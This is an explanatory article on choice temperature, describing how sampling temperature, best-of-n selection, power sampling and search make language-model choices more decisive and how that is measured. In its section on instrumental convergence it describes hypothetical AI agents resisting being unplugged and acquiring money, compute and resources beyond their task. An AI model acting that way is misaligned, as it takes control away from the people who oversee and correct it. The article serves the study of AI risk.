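# How best-of-n selection, search and longer reasoning change an AI system's choice temperature

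## What is choice temperature, and why does it matter for instrumental goals?

Choice temperature measures how reliably an agent takes the better of two options when the difference between them is small. An agent with a low choice temperature almost always takes the better option, even if it is only slightly better, while one with a high choice temperature chooses almost at random unless the difference is large. The idea comes from the theory of stochastic choice, which psychologists and economists developed because people given the same options twice often choose differently. The theory gives each option a probability of being chosen, which rises with the option's value.

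Language models also choose at random, drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another according to a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can often get better answers without retraining the model by drawing many answers and either keeping the best or taking a vote, by searching ahead through possible actions, or by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. The computing power these methods use is called inference-time compute. These methods can concentrate probability on higher-scoring answers, which is roughly what a lower choice temperature does.

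This matters for a well-known argument about AI risk, that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and to gather resources. That reason may be weak, though, and a weak reason affects a decisive agent's choices much more than an erratic agent's.

### The softmax rule

The usual formula for stochastic choice is the softmax rule. Suppose that each option r on a menu has a value V(r), for instance its expected utility: the average of how good its possible outcomes are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities. The agent then takes r with probability

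P(r) = exp(βV(r)) / Σⱼ exp(βV(j)),

where the sum runs over every option j on the menu. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, and the choice temperature is T = 1/β. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, whatever their values. As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the option with the highest value (or spreads evenly over the top options, if several tie).

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses the rule to measure how closely language models follow expected utility, and notes that people arrived at it in three separate ways. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on what else is available. The economist Daniel McFadden derived it in 1974 from a model of noisy utility. Physicists already had it as the Boltzmann distribution, where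 T is physical temperature.

With two options the rule becomes very simple. Let a be better than b, and write Δ for the value gap V(a) − V(b). Dividing P(a) by P(b) cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(βΔ). Taking logarithms gives

log [P(a)/P(b)] = βΔ, or equally P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The log-odds of choosing the better of two options equal the inverse temperature, β, times the gap in value, Δ. If the gap is 0.01 and β = 1, the agent picks the better option about 50.2% of the time. An observer would need some 160,000 choices before that excess over one half reached two standard errors, so for practical purposes the agent is indifferent. With the same gap, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 100 and 99.995% of the time at β = 1,000. Only the product βΔ matters, so a gap ten times as large at a tenth of the inverse temperature gives the same probabilities.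 As a rough rule, an agent picks the better option nine times in ten when the gap is about 2.2 times its choice temperature.

These numbers are meaningful only on a fixed scale of value, because multiplying every value by 100 and dividing β by 100 leaves every choice probability unchanged. Helzner therefore sets the worst outcome in a study to 0 and the best to 1. On that scale, an agent with β = 1 is very erratic. When offered the best outcome against the worst, it takes the best only 73% of the time. Helzner also limits comparisons of β to choices within a single study design, because 0 and 1 stand for different things where the outcomes differ.

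When there are many options, an agent can favor the best one over each alternative and still rarely choose it. Suppose one option is better by 0.01 than each of 99 others, which are all equally good. At β = 100, the agent would choose it over any single alternative 73% of the time, but would choose it from the full set only 2.7% of the time. An inferior option can also become more likely as β rises. Helzner proves that an option gains probability for as long as its value exceeds the current average, weighted by how often the agent takes each option. With values of 1, 0.9 and 0, the middle option has a 33% share at β = 0, about 42% at β = 2, and 12% at β = 20. Its initial gain comes mostly from the agent choosing the worst option less often.

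### The same rule as noisy maximisation

McFadden's derivation gives the softmax rule a second interpretation, in which the agent always maximises but sees the values with random errors. Each value V(r) has an error T·ε added to it, with ε drawn independently for each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule exactly, and the scale of the errors, T, is the choice temperature.

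The two-option case can be proved directly. The agent picks a when V(a) + Tε₁ exceeds V(b) + Tε₂, that is, when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than Δ/T. The difference of two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, as *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) states in its model of human judgements. A standard logistic variable falls below Δ/T with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which is the two-option formula because 1/T = β.

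The exact match depends on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed errors produce a similar S-shaped curve, in what is called the Thurstone–Mosteller model. But *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that normal errors yield no formula like softmax and break Luce's axiom. The difference is small for most purposes, and in both models the chance of a mistake depends on how large the gap is relative to the noise. The standard deviation of Gumbel noise is about 1.28 times T, so an agent with T = 0.01 misjudges each option by roughly 0.013. It will often choose the worse of two options when the gap between them is 0.01, but almost never when the gap is 0.1.

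The formula does not specify what the noise consists of. In a person it might be a slip of attention or an imprecise estimate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) identifies the noise in a language model that answers with a single token. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A setting called the sampling temperature, usually written τ, rescales the logits, and a softmax then turns them into probabilities. The paper shows that drawing a token this way is the same as adding Gumbel noise of scale τ to the original logits and taking the token with the highest total.

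Sampling temperature governs how reliably a model emits the token with the highest logit, while choice temperature governs how reliably it takes the option with the highest value. Buchanan and Foster link the two by assuming that logits rise linearly with value, by κ per unit. Then β = κ/τ, where τ is the sampling temperature and β is the inverse of the choice temperature. If κ is near zero, because the model's logits barely differ between better and worse options, modestly lowering the sampling temperature does little to improve its choices.

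Real choosers only approximate the softmax rule. Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between financial assets and found that adding a third asset, plainly worse than one already on offer, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other, which Luce's axiom forbids. A more cautious notion is therefore the effective choice temperature, which is the temperature of the softmax rule that best reproduces how often a whole system takes the higher-valued option as the value gap varies. The system may be a model alone or a model with the selection and search its developers have built around it.

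### Base policies, scorers and tilting

The base policy is the distribution over outputs or actions before any selection or search, such as the distribution of answers a language model gives when someone samples from it. The scorer is whatever ranks the candidate outputs or actions. It may be a test suite for a computer program, a value function (an estimate of how well things will go from a given position), or the model itself.

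Another common scorer is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. That training again uses the two-option softmax, called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. The gap between two scores therefore estimates the log-odds that a human rater prefers the first answer. That gap can differ greatly from the gap in true value.

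Exponential tilting combines a base policy with a scorer. It multiplies the base probability π₀(y) of each output y by exp(β × score(y)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For two outputs this gives

log-odds after tilting = log-odds under the base policy + β × (gap in score).

If the base policy is uniform, the first term vanishes and we get the ordinary softmax rule. Otherwise, selection has to overcome the base policy's starting probabilities. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) derives the same structure for a person who is deliberating. The person's utilities and initial bias towards some options stay fixed, while the noise level depends on how long they think. The ordinary softmax rule applies only when there is no initial bias.

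The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, P, has moved from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. Moving from a coin toss between two options to a 73% preference for one of them gives a KL divergence of 0.11 in natural-log units, and moving all the way to certainty gives 0.69. Among all distributions at a given KL divergence from the base policy (what the model would do unaided), a tilted one has the highest average score, so tilting is the benchmark for any other method of selection.

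### From a reason to a prediction

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games. The robot can't win any more games once someone unplugs it, so preventing this has a higher expected utility than allowing it. Money and computing power would also help the robot win, and its utility function doesn't penalize stealing them.

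The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means, such as survival and resources, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Taken alone, the first half establishes a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by other reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. Her tiredness is a reason to stay in, but if she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs it, and anyone who predicted what she would do from her tiredness alone would be wrong. Bostrom allows for this. He writes that agents would care about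 their own survival "to some degree", and that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may find that the investment is not worthwhile.

An action's instrumental advantage is the extra expected value it has because it provides such means. Predicting whether an agent will take the action also requires knowing its downsides, as judged by the agent's own values. Suppose an action that secures more computing power has an instrumental advantage of 0.03, but the time and risk involved reduce its expected value by 0.02. The net gap is 0.01, so the probabilities are the same as in the earlier example: 50.2% at β = 1, 73% at β = 100 and 99.995% at β = 1,000. If the time and risk instead reduce its expected value by 0.04, the net gap is −0.01, and the same increase in β lowers the action's probability from 49.8% to 27% and then to 0.005%. A higher β therefore makes the action more likely only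 when its instrumental advantage outweighs its downsides.

When the balance favours pursuing an instrumental goal, choice temperature determines how small the advantage can be and still affect behaviour. Bostrom gives an example, though he does not describe it in terms of temperature. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, then uses spare resources to check that there really are 32. Each further check makes it slightly surer. The benefits shrink steeply, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

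That conclusion holds only if the choice temperature is zero or close to it. Suppose the first check is worth 0.01 more than stopping, the second 0.001 and the third 0.0001. At β = 1,000, the agent makes the first check almost certainly, the second with a probability of 73% and the third with a probability of 52%. Under the plain softmax rule, it still makes the third check about half the time, but from indifference, and the gain from checking has no visible effect on its behaviour. Only an exact maximiser keeps checking because of ever smaller gains.

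Exact maximisation is also a common assumption in formal work on the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that always follows a strategy with the highest available expected utility, and acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. Tarsney and the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad differ on whether power is a convergent goal for such an agent, but the question of temperature arises even if it is.

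Choice temperature is also distinct from intelligence, at least in theory. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. But an agent might recognise that an action is better by 0.01 and still choose almost at random. In the softmax rule, V represents how good the agent recognises each action to be, and β represents how decisively it chooses the better one.

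The base policy also matters, because a language model may rarely propose most of the actions that worry Omohundro and Bostrom on its own. If the base policy gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand against an ordinary alternative, and the action scores 0.01 higher, tilting with β = 100 raises its probability to only 0.27%. With β = 1,000, the probability rises to about 96%. When the scorer prefers the action, a low starting probability therefore gives some protection against weak selection but very little against strong selection.

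In that calculation, the model's weights, and so its base policy, are the same at β = 100 and β = 1,000. Only the amount of selection on top of that policy differs. A developer who samples fifty candidate plans and executes the highest-scoring one is running a more decisive system than a developer who executes the first plan sampled. How much more decisive depends on the number of candidates and how their scores vary.

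Longer reasoning may have a similar effect. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) showed people and language models a series of samples and asked them to identify which of four buttons was biased towards red. After fifteen samples, the button that OpenAI's GPT-5 chose had a 52% probability of being the right one, given the evidence it had seen. With extended reasoning, that probability was 80%. Some of the gain probably comes from weighing the evidence better, and some from more consistently choosing the button it judges most likely. Guiomar and colleagues fit separate parameters for the memory of past samples and for the sharpness of the final choice, using a softmax rule for the latter.

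## How can an AI system's choice temperature be measured?

To measure a system's choice temperature, an experimenter offers it many pairs of options with known values, repeats each pair, and records how often the system chooses the better option. That rate should rise from about 50% when the two values are nearly equal towards 100% when they are far apart, and the steepness of the rise gives the inverse temperature β.

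The gaps have to suit the system. If a system takes the better option in all of 100 trials at a gap of 0.1, its β is probably above 35, but it could be 100 or 10,000. Buchanan and Foster show that the information each choice gives about the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one of the two options. This product is 0.25 when the system is indifferent and less than 0.01 when it takes one option 99% of the time. They suggest first testing a broad range of pairs to find the point of indifference, then running many repetitions near it.

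The experimenter can read the log-odds directly from the logits of an open-weight model that answers with a single token, without repeating the question. With most closed models, or with a system that reasons, votes or searches before it acts, the experimenter has to ask repeatedly and count the choices. Buchanan and Foster gave the closed models each pair of options 20 times in each order.

### Slope, bias and lapses

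Temperature is not the only thing that affects the choice rate. Let Δ now be the value of the option shown first minus the value of the one shown second, so that it can be negative. A common curve for the probability of choosing the first option is

P(first) = ℓ + (1 − 2ℓ) / (1 + exp(−β(Δ + b))).

The slope is β. The bias, b, makes the system choose as if the first option were worth b more than it is. The lapse rate, ℓ, is how often the system picks the worse option even when the gap is very large. Psychologists fit such curves to perceptual judgements. For example, *Sensory adaptation and pupil-linked arousal support flexible evidence accumulation* uses a curve of this form for judgements about whether a moving stimulus has changed direction.

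A bias moves the curve sideways without changing its steepness. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B) favoured the first-listed portfolio by 1.38 in log-odds, about the same effect as an extra 2.2 percentage points of expected return. Buchanan and Foster removed the bias by showing each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds of choosing the first-listed portfolio. The subtraction cancels the pull towards the first position, which is the same in both orders, and keeps the effect of the difference in value, which changes sign when the order is reversed.

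Position affects choices most when the gap between the options is small. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios were built to be equally good. Ignoring position bias therefore causes the largest errors at small gaps, where choice temperature matters most.

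Lapses distort estimates of β most at large gaps. Suppose β is 100, the lapse rate is 2%, and β is estimated from the choice rate at a single gap, ignoring lapses. At a gap of 0.01, the estimate is 95, which is nearly right. At a gap of 0.1, the system takes the better option 98% of the time, which gives an estimate of 39. At a gap of 1, the rate is still 98%, so the estimate falls to 3.9. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* notes that estimating the lapse rate along with the slope, instead of fixing it in advance, reduces this kind of error.

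Estimating a lapse rate requires very easy choices, and even errors on the easiest pairs in a test may only reflect a low β. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts as lapses only the errors that remain at the curve's asymptote, where a larger gap no longer improves accuracy. Biases that shift from trial to trial can also look like lapses, as *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows.

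With language models, some apparent lapses come from the experimenter's software. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier results in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* after finding that a 1,024-token limit had made some models return empty answers. The software had silently replaced these with fixed actions, which looked like the models' choices.

### Why β needs a value scale

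Choices depend only on the product βΔ, so no amount of choice data can identify β and Δ separately. Pechon-Elkins and Chun make the same point by noting that their fitted parameter has units of one over payoff, so multiplying the payoffs by s divides the parameter by s.

Estimates of β can therefore look very different depending on the units of utility. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of β between 4 and 16 for people, with utilities running from 0 to 1. The paper's own model measures value in dollars, and a typical user values an answer at about half a cent. On that scale the same estimates become 800 to 3,200. People's choices are no more decisive after the change of units, because the choice temperature is still between a sixteenth and a quarter of the typical stake.

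In Buchanan and Foster's model, β = κ/τ, where κ reflects how well the model's logits separate the options and τ is the sampling temperature. If a provider doesn't disclose τ, we also can't tell from choices alone whether a steep curve comes from a high κ or a low τ.

Temperatures are comparable only when values are measured on a common scale, such as dollars or the probability of being right. They are even harder to compare when researchers infer the values from the system's own choices, because a system with strong preferences and noisy choices then produces the same data as one with weak preferences and steady choices. Such a study measures decisiveness, the typical size of βΔ over the options it tests.

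The system must also respond to the values used in the measurement. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted a softmax rule to seven models' play in a bluffing game, using a utility formula that didn't match the payoffs of the game as played. Predicting that each model bluffs at its own constant rate (between 11% and 73%) worked at least as well on held-out choices as every equilibrium or softmax-based alternative they tried. They now treat the fitted parameter as a summary of behaviour under particular payoffs, not as a measure of rationality. When a constant rate predicts this well, the fitted slope is poor evidence about temperature.

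### How averaging over contexts misleads

Biases can also differ from one prompt to the next, and pooling the prompts then makes a decisive system look erratic. Suppose a system has β = 10 and no lapses, and half the prompts shift the gap it perceives by +0.5 while the other half shift it by −0.5. When the true gap is 0.2, the system perceives a gap of 0.7 on the first half and takes the better option 99.9% of the time. On the second half it perceives a gap of −0.3 and takes the better option 4.7% of the time. The pooled rate is about 52%, which implies a β of about 0.5 under the plain softmax rule. Without the shifts, the rate would have been 88%.

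The error comes from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. The two log-odds are 7 and −3, which average to 2, and dividing by the gap of 0.2 gives the correct β of 10. Experimenters can't simply average log-odds calculated from counted choices, because an option chosen 20 times out of 20 has infinite log-odds. They usually fit one slope to all the data instead, with a separate bias for each kind of prompt.

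A plot of the pooled rates can show the problem. In this example, the rates stay close to 50% for small gaps, then reach 75% at a gap of 0.5 and 99.7% at a gap of 1. No single logistic curve is this flat in the middle and then rises this sharply.

For some purposes the pooled rate is still the right number. A company that can't control how its users phrase their requests may only want to know how often the deployed system takes the better option, which is 52% of the time at a gap of 0.2. But the low effective β would mislead anyone trying to improve the system. Raising the true β from 10 to 1,000 would leave the pooled rate at 50%. The system would make fewer random errors, but it would follow its shifted perceptions more closely, so its systematic errors would remain.

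### Fitting the curve to a language model

In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o mini follows the softmax rule, which economists also call quantal response. They described two boxes of red and blue balls to the model and gave the probability of selecting each box. They then told the model the colour of a ball from the selected box and asked which box had been selected. The model wrote out a short calculation before answering.

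The value gap in this task can be calculated exactly. In one example, all the balls in the left box and half of those in the right box are red, and the left box has a 20% chance of being selected. After a red ball is drawn, Bayes' rule gives the left box a probability of one third and the right box two thirds. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value gap is one third in favor of "right".

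Huang and colleagues ran 400 such scenarios 20 times each at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their fitted parameter, λ, was infinite at 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. An appendix gives double the last two values, 26.49 and 17.86, probably because it uses different units. The paper scores a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0, which doubles every value gap, so β on a scale from 0 to 1 is twice λ. With these values of β, if one box has a 55% probability of being correct, the model would choose it 93% of the time at a sampling temperature of 0.5 and 86% at 1.

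These results support the modest conclusion that GPT-4o mini's choices follow the probabilities and are noisy when the sampling temperature is above zero. They don't establish how much the sampling temperature changes the slope, because the standard errors in the appendix are 10.23 and 5.44 and the two finite slopes differ by less than one standard error. The data also can't test whether halving the sampling temperature doubles β, as it would if the answer were a single token with logits proportional to value. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5, but with these errors the true ratio could easily be 1 or 2.

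One reason for the imprecision is that few of the scenarios are hard. Every probability in the design is a multiple of one fifth, and some are 0 or 1, so the answer is certain in half of the 400 scenarios. One box has no chance of selection in 120 scenarios, and the ball's colour rules out one box in another 80. The left box has a probability strictly between 40% and 60% in only 36 scenarios.

The infinite value at a sampling temperature of 0 also needs careful interpretation. The appendix attributes it to complete separation, meaning the probabilities divided the model's choices perfectly into left and right, so a steeper curve always fitted better. But apart from exact ties, the smallest gap in the design is about 0.05, and a system with a β of 200 would make almost no errors at that gap, so its choices would look the same.

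Huang and colleagues also added a copy of every observation with left and right swapped before fitting the curve. This forces the curve through 50% at indifference, so the fit can't show a preference for one side. If the model preferred one side, the mirroring would combine data shifted in opposite directions, as in the pooling example, and make β look too low. They report no lapse rate either, so occasional arithmetic mistakes by the model would also flatten the slope.

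### Are larger models more decisive?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They fitted a random-utility model that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and variance. Larger language models expressed more confident preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The rate of cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models.

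This shows that decisiveness rose, but a fall in choice temperature is only one possible reason. The utilities were estimated from the choices themselves, so the larger models' choices may have been less noisy, or their utilities may have been further apart. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the counts from both orders of each pair. A model that always picks the first option then scores 50%, the same as one that chooses at random, so some of the apparent gain in decisiveness could come from a decline in position bias. Their accuracy measure can't show whether choice temperature fell, because it records only which option a model prefers and so treats choosing an option 51% of the time the same as choosing it 99% of the time.

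Buchanan and Foster's slopes are easier to compare because the unit of value is one percentage point of expected return. The choice temperature is 1/κ at a sampling temperature of 1 with position bias removed.

| Open-weight model | Slope κ (log-odds per point of return) | Choice temperature (points of return) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 6.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 10.2 |
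| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.7 |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model is more decisive. Size predicts decisiveness poorly across families, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama has a higher choice temperature than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen. Among the closed models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a steeper slope than the larger Claude 4.6 Sonnet (0.39 compared with 0.28). GPT-4o mini's slope was also steeper than GPT-4o's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

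Even these slopes depend on the test. Rewording the prompt cut Qwen 3 (8B)'s slope from 0.31 to 0.19. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random instead of choosing them for statistical efficiency, every open-weight model's slope rose by 7% to 47%. The efficient design favours pairs that are far apart, so the log-odds probably grow less than in proportion to the gap when the gap is large. If so, a β estimated from large gaps understates how decisive a model is about small ones.

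Other measures of decisiveness don't rise steadily with size either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared how models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters spread their preferences over destinations. The most popular destination received 9% of the probability in the smallest model and about 17% in the other two. The number of different destinations fell from 100 in the smallest model to 32 in the middle one, then rose to 54 in the largest. The models' preferences were nearly uncorrelated, so the larger models didn't just hold the smaller ones' preferences more decisively. Training matters as well as size. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally more decisive and consistent in risky choices than conversational ones.

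Fitted utilities predict recent models' choices well at any size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in four domains, including countries and policies, and they predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, the only one of the seven with a parameter count in its name. But the paper then used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports what its subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". A low choice temperature on questions about preferences may therefore not carry over to how a model acts.

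## Does a lower sampling temperature make a language model's behaviour more decisive?

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature is the simplest way to make its answers less random, because it makes the model more likely to emit the most probable next token. The effect on the choice is easy to calculate if the whole answer is one token, such as "A" or "B". But if the model writes out a plan or reasoning first, a lower temperature can make the better action more or less likely.

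If a token has probability p at a sampling temperature of 1, the model draws it at temperature τ with probability proportional to p^(1/τ). This multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by 1/τ. A model that answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time at τ = 1 will answer "A" 69% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 84% of the time at τ = 0.25. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, so the software takes the most likely token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

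Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens whatever preference the model already has. If "B" is the better option, lowering the temperature reduces how often the model chooses it from 40% to 31% and then to 16%.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Lowering the sampling temperature rescales each token's distribution separately. Another approach is to raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescale the results to sum to one. This gives the power distribution, a softmax rule over complete answers with log-probability as the value and α as the inverse temperature.

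It would be natural to assume that sampling at τ = 1/α draws from the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it does not. Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a candidate for the next token, x:

low temperature: (Σ p(x, continuation))^α

power distribution: Σ p(x, continuation)^α

Both sums run over every way the answer could continue after x. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities and then raises the total to the power, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer to the power before adding. A token whose probability comes from many unlikely continuations therefore gets a much lower probability under the power distribution than under low-temperature sampling.

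Suppose a model begins its answer with token a 40% of the time and token b 60% of the time. Only one continuation can follow a, but six equally likely ones can follow b, so each complete answer starting with b has a probability of 0.1. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each token. The weights are then 0.4² = 0.16 for a and 0.6² = 0.36 for b, so the chance of picking a falls from 40% to about 31%. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete answer instead. The weight for a is still 0.16, but the total for b is only 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the chance of picking a rises to about 73%. With a power of 4, the chance is about 16% under low-temperature sampling and 98% under the power distribution.

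Greedy decoding doesn't find the most likely answer here either. It starts with b and ends with an answer that has probability 0.1, although another answer has probability 0.4.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for the disagreement between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution. The odds of token a over token b under the power distribution equal the low-temperature odds multiplied by exp((α − 1)(H_b − H_a)). Here H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of the continuations after each token, which measure how widely the probability is spread. Rényi entropy is 0 for a certain outcome and log 6 for six equally likely ones. In the example the factor is 6, which raises the odds from 0.44 to 2.67. The two methods give the same odds when H_a and H_b are equal, which is always the case for the last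 token of an answer because nothing follows it.

Whether this look-ahead helps depends on what the continuations contain. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it helps. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and guessing 60%. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling cuts planning to about 16%, while the power distribution raises it to about 55%. Overall, the model answers correctly 71% of the time under ordinary sampling, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution. Low temperature makes guessing, the worse strategy, more common, but accuracy still rises slightly because the model becomes more reliable after either start.

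The look-ahead can also reverse the model's preference between actions. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a and b are two actions, and the six continuations of b are six wordings of the same decision. The model favours b by 60% to 40%, but the power distribution favours a, only because b has more wordings. If the six continuations are instead six different actions, a is by far the model's most likely action, and low-temperature sampling makes it less likely. Neither method sharpens the choice between actions themselves, which would require adding up the probability of every text that leads to the same action before applying the power.

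### Reasoning gains from power sampling

Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when that sum is unknown. The sampler starts from a draft and rewrites everything after a randomly chosen position. It accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each one. Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten such attempts per block. On their maths problems, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

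The experiments used three small models with α = 4. MATH500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks with tests. The last column shows results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature (τ = 0.25) | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
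|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beats it on programming, which the training did not cover. But low temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of the gain over ordinary sampling in every row, without extra computation. The difference between the low-temperature and power-sampling columns is therefore the fair measure of what sequence-level sharpening adds, and it ranges from 3 to about 15 percentage points.

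Later samplers are faster or more accurate. Ji and colleagues' method drafts eight ways the text could go on after each of eight candidate continuations, and favours candidates whose drafts are probable. In the slowest case, the method cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 68.2% at low temperature and 57.7% with ordinary sampling.

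Ji and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.25 reduced its MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their power sampler raised it slightly, to 50.2%. A lower sampling temperature can therefore make even a well-trained model choose worse.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep Karan and Du's algorithm but change where it rewrites. A proof may depend on an early choice between two strategies, and a random rewriting position usually falls after that choice. Their sampler is more likely to rewrite from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. When they rewrote from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from positions with the smallest jumps. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a harder mathematics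 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.8% with ordinary sampling, 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with random rewriting positions and 13.1% with positions chosen by the new method.

### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue that these gains don't come from the power distribution. They think the samplers run too briefly to reach it, and instead search for probable text in a way that hardly depends on α.

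This happens because two drafts of a passage often differ in log-probability by tens of units. With a difference of 20, the power distribution favours the likelier draft by a factor of e^40 when α = 2 and e^80 when α = 4. The sampler would keep the likelier draft virtually every time at either setting, before any correction for how it proposed the drafts. Talwar and colleagues found that Karan and Du's sampler behaves more like a hill climber as α rises, rarely accepting a change unless it makes the text more probable.

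Power-SMC, a method that develops many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones, had a similar problem. Only about eight of 64 partial answers still carried meaningful weight after 64 tokens. The final answers had nearly the same log-probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4.

If the samplers are really searching, a plain search should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this by running 16 low-temperature samples side by side. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable samples and copied them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. The plain search and Power-SMC also scored within a point of each other on the two other models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the plain search trailed Power-SMC by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Generating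 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability scored slightly higher than Power-SMC there.

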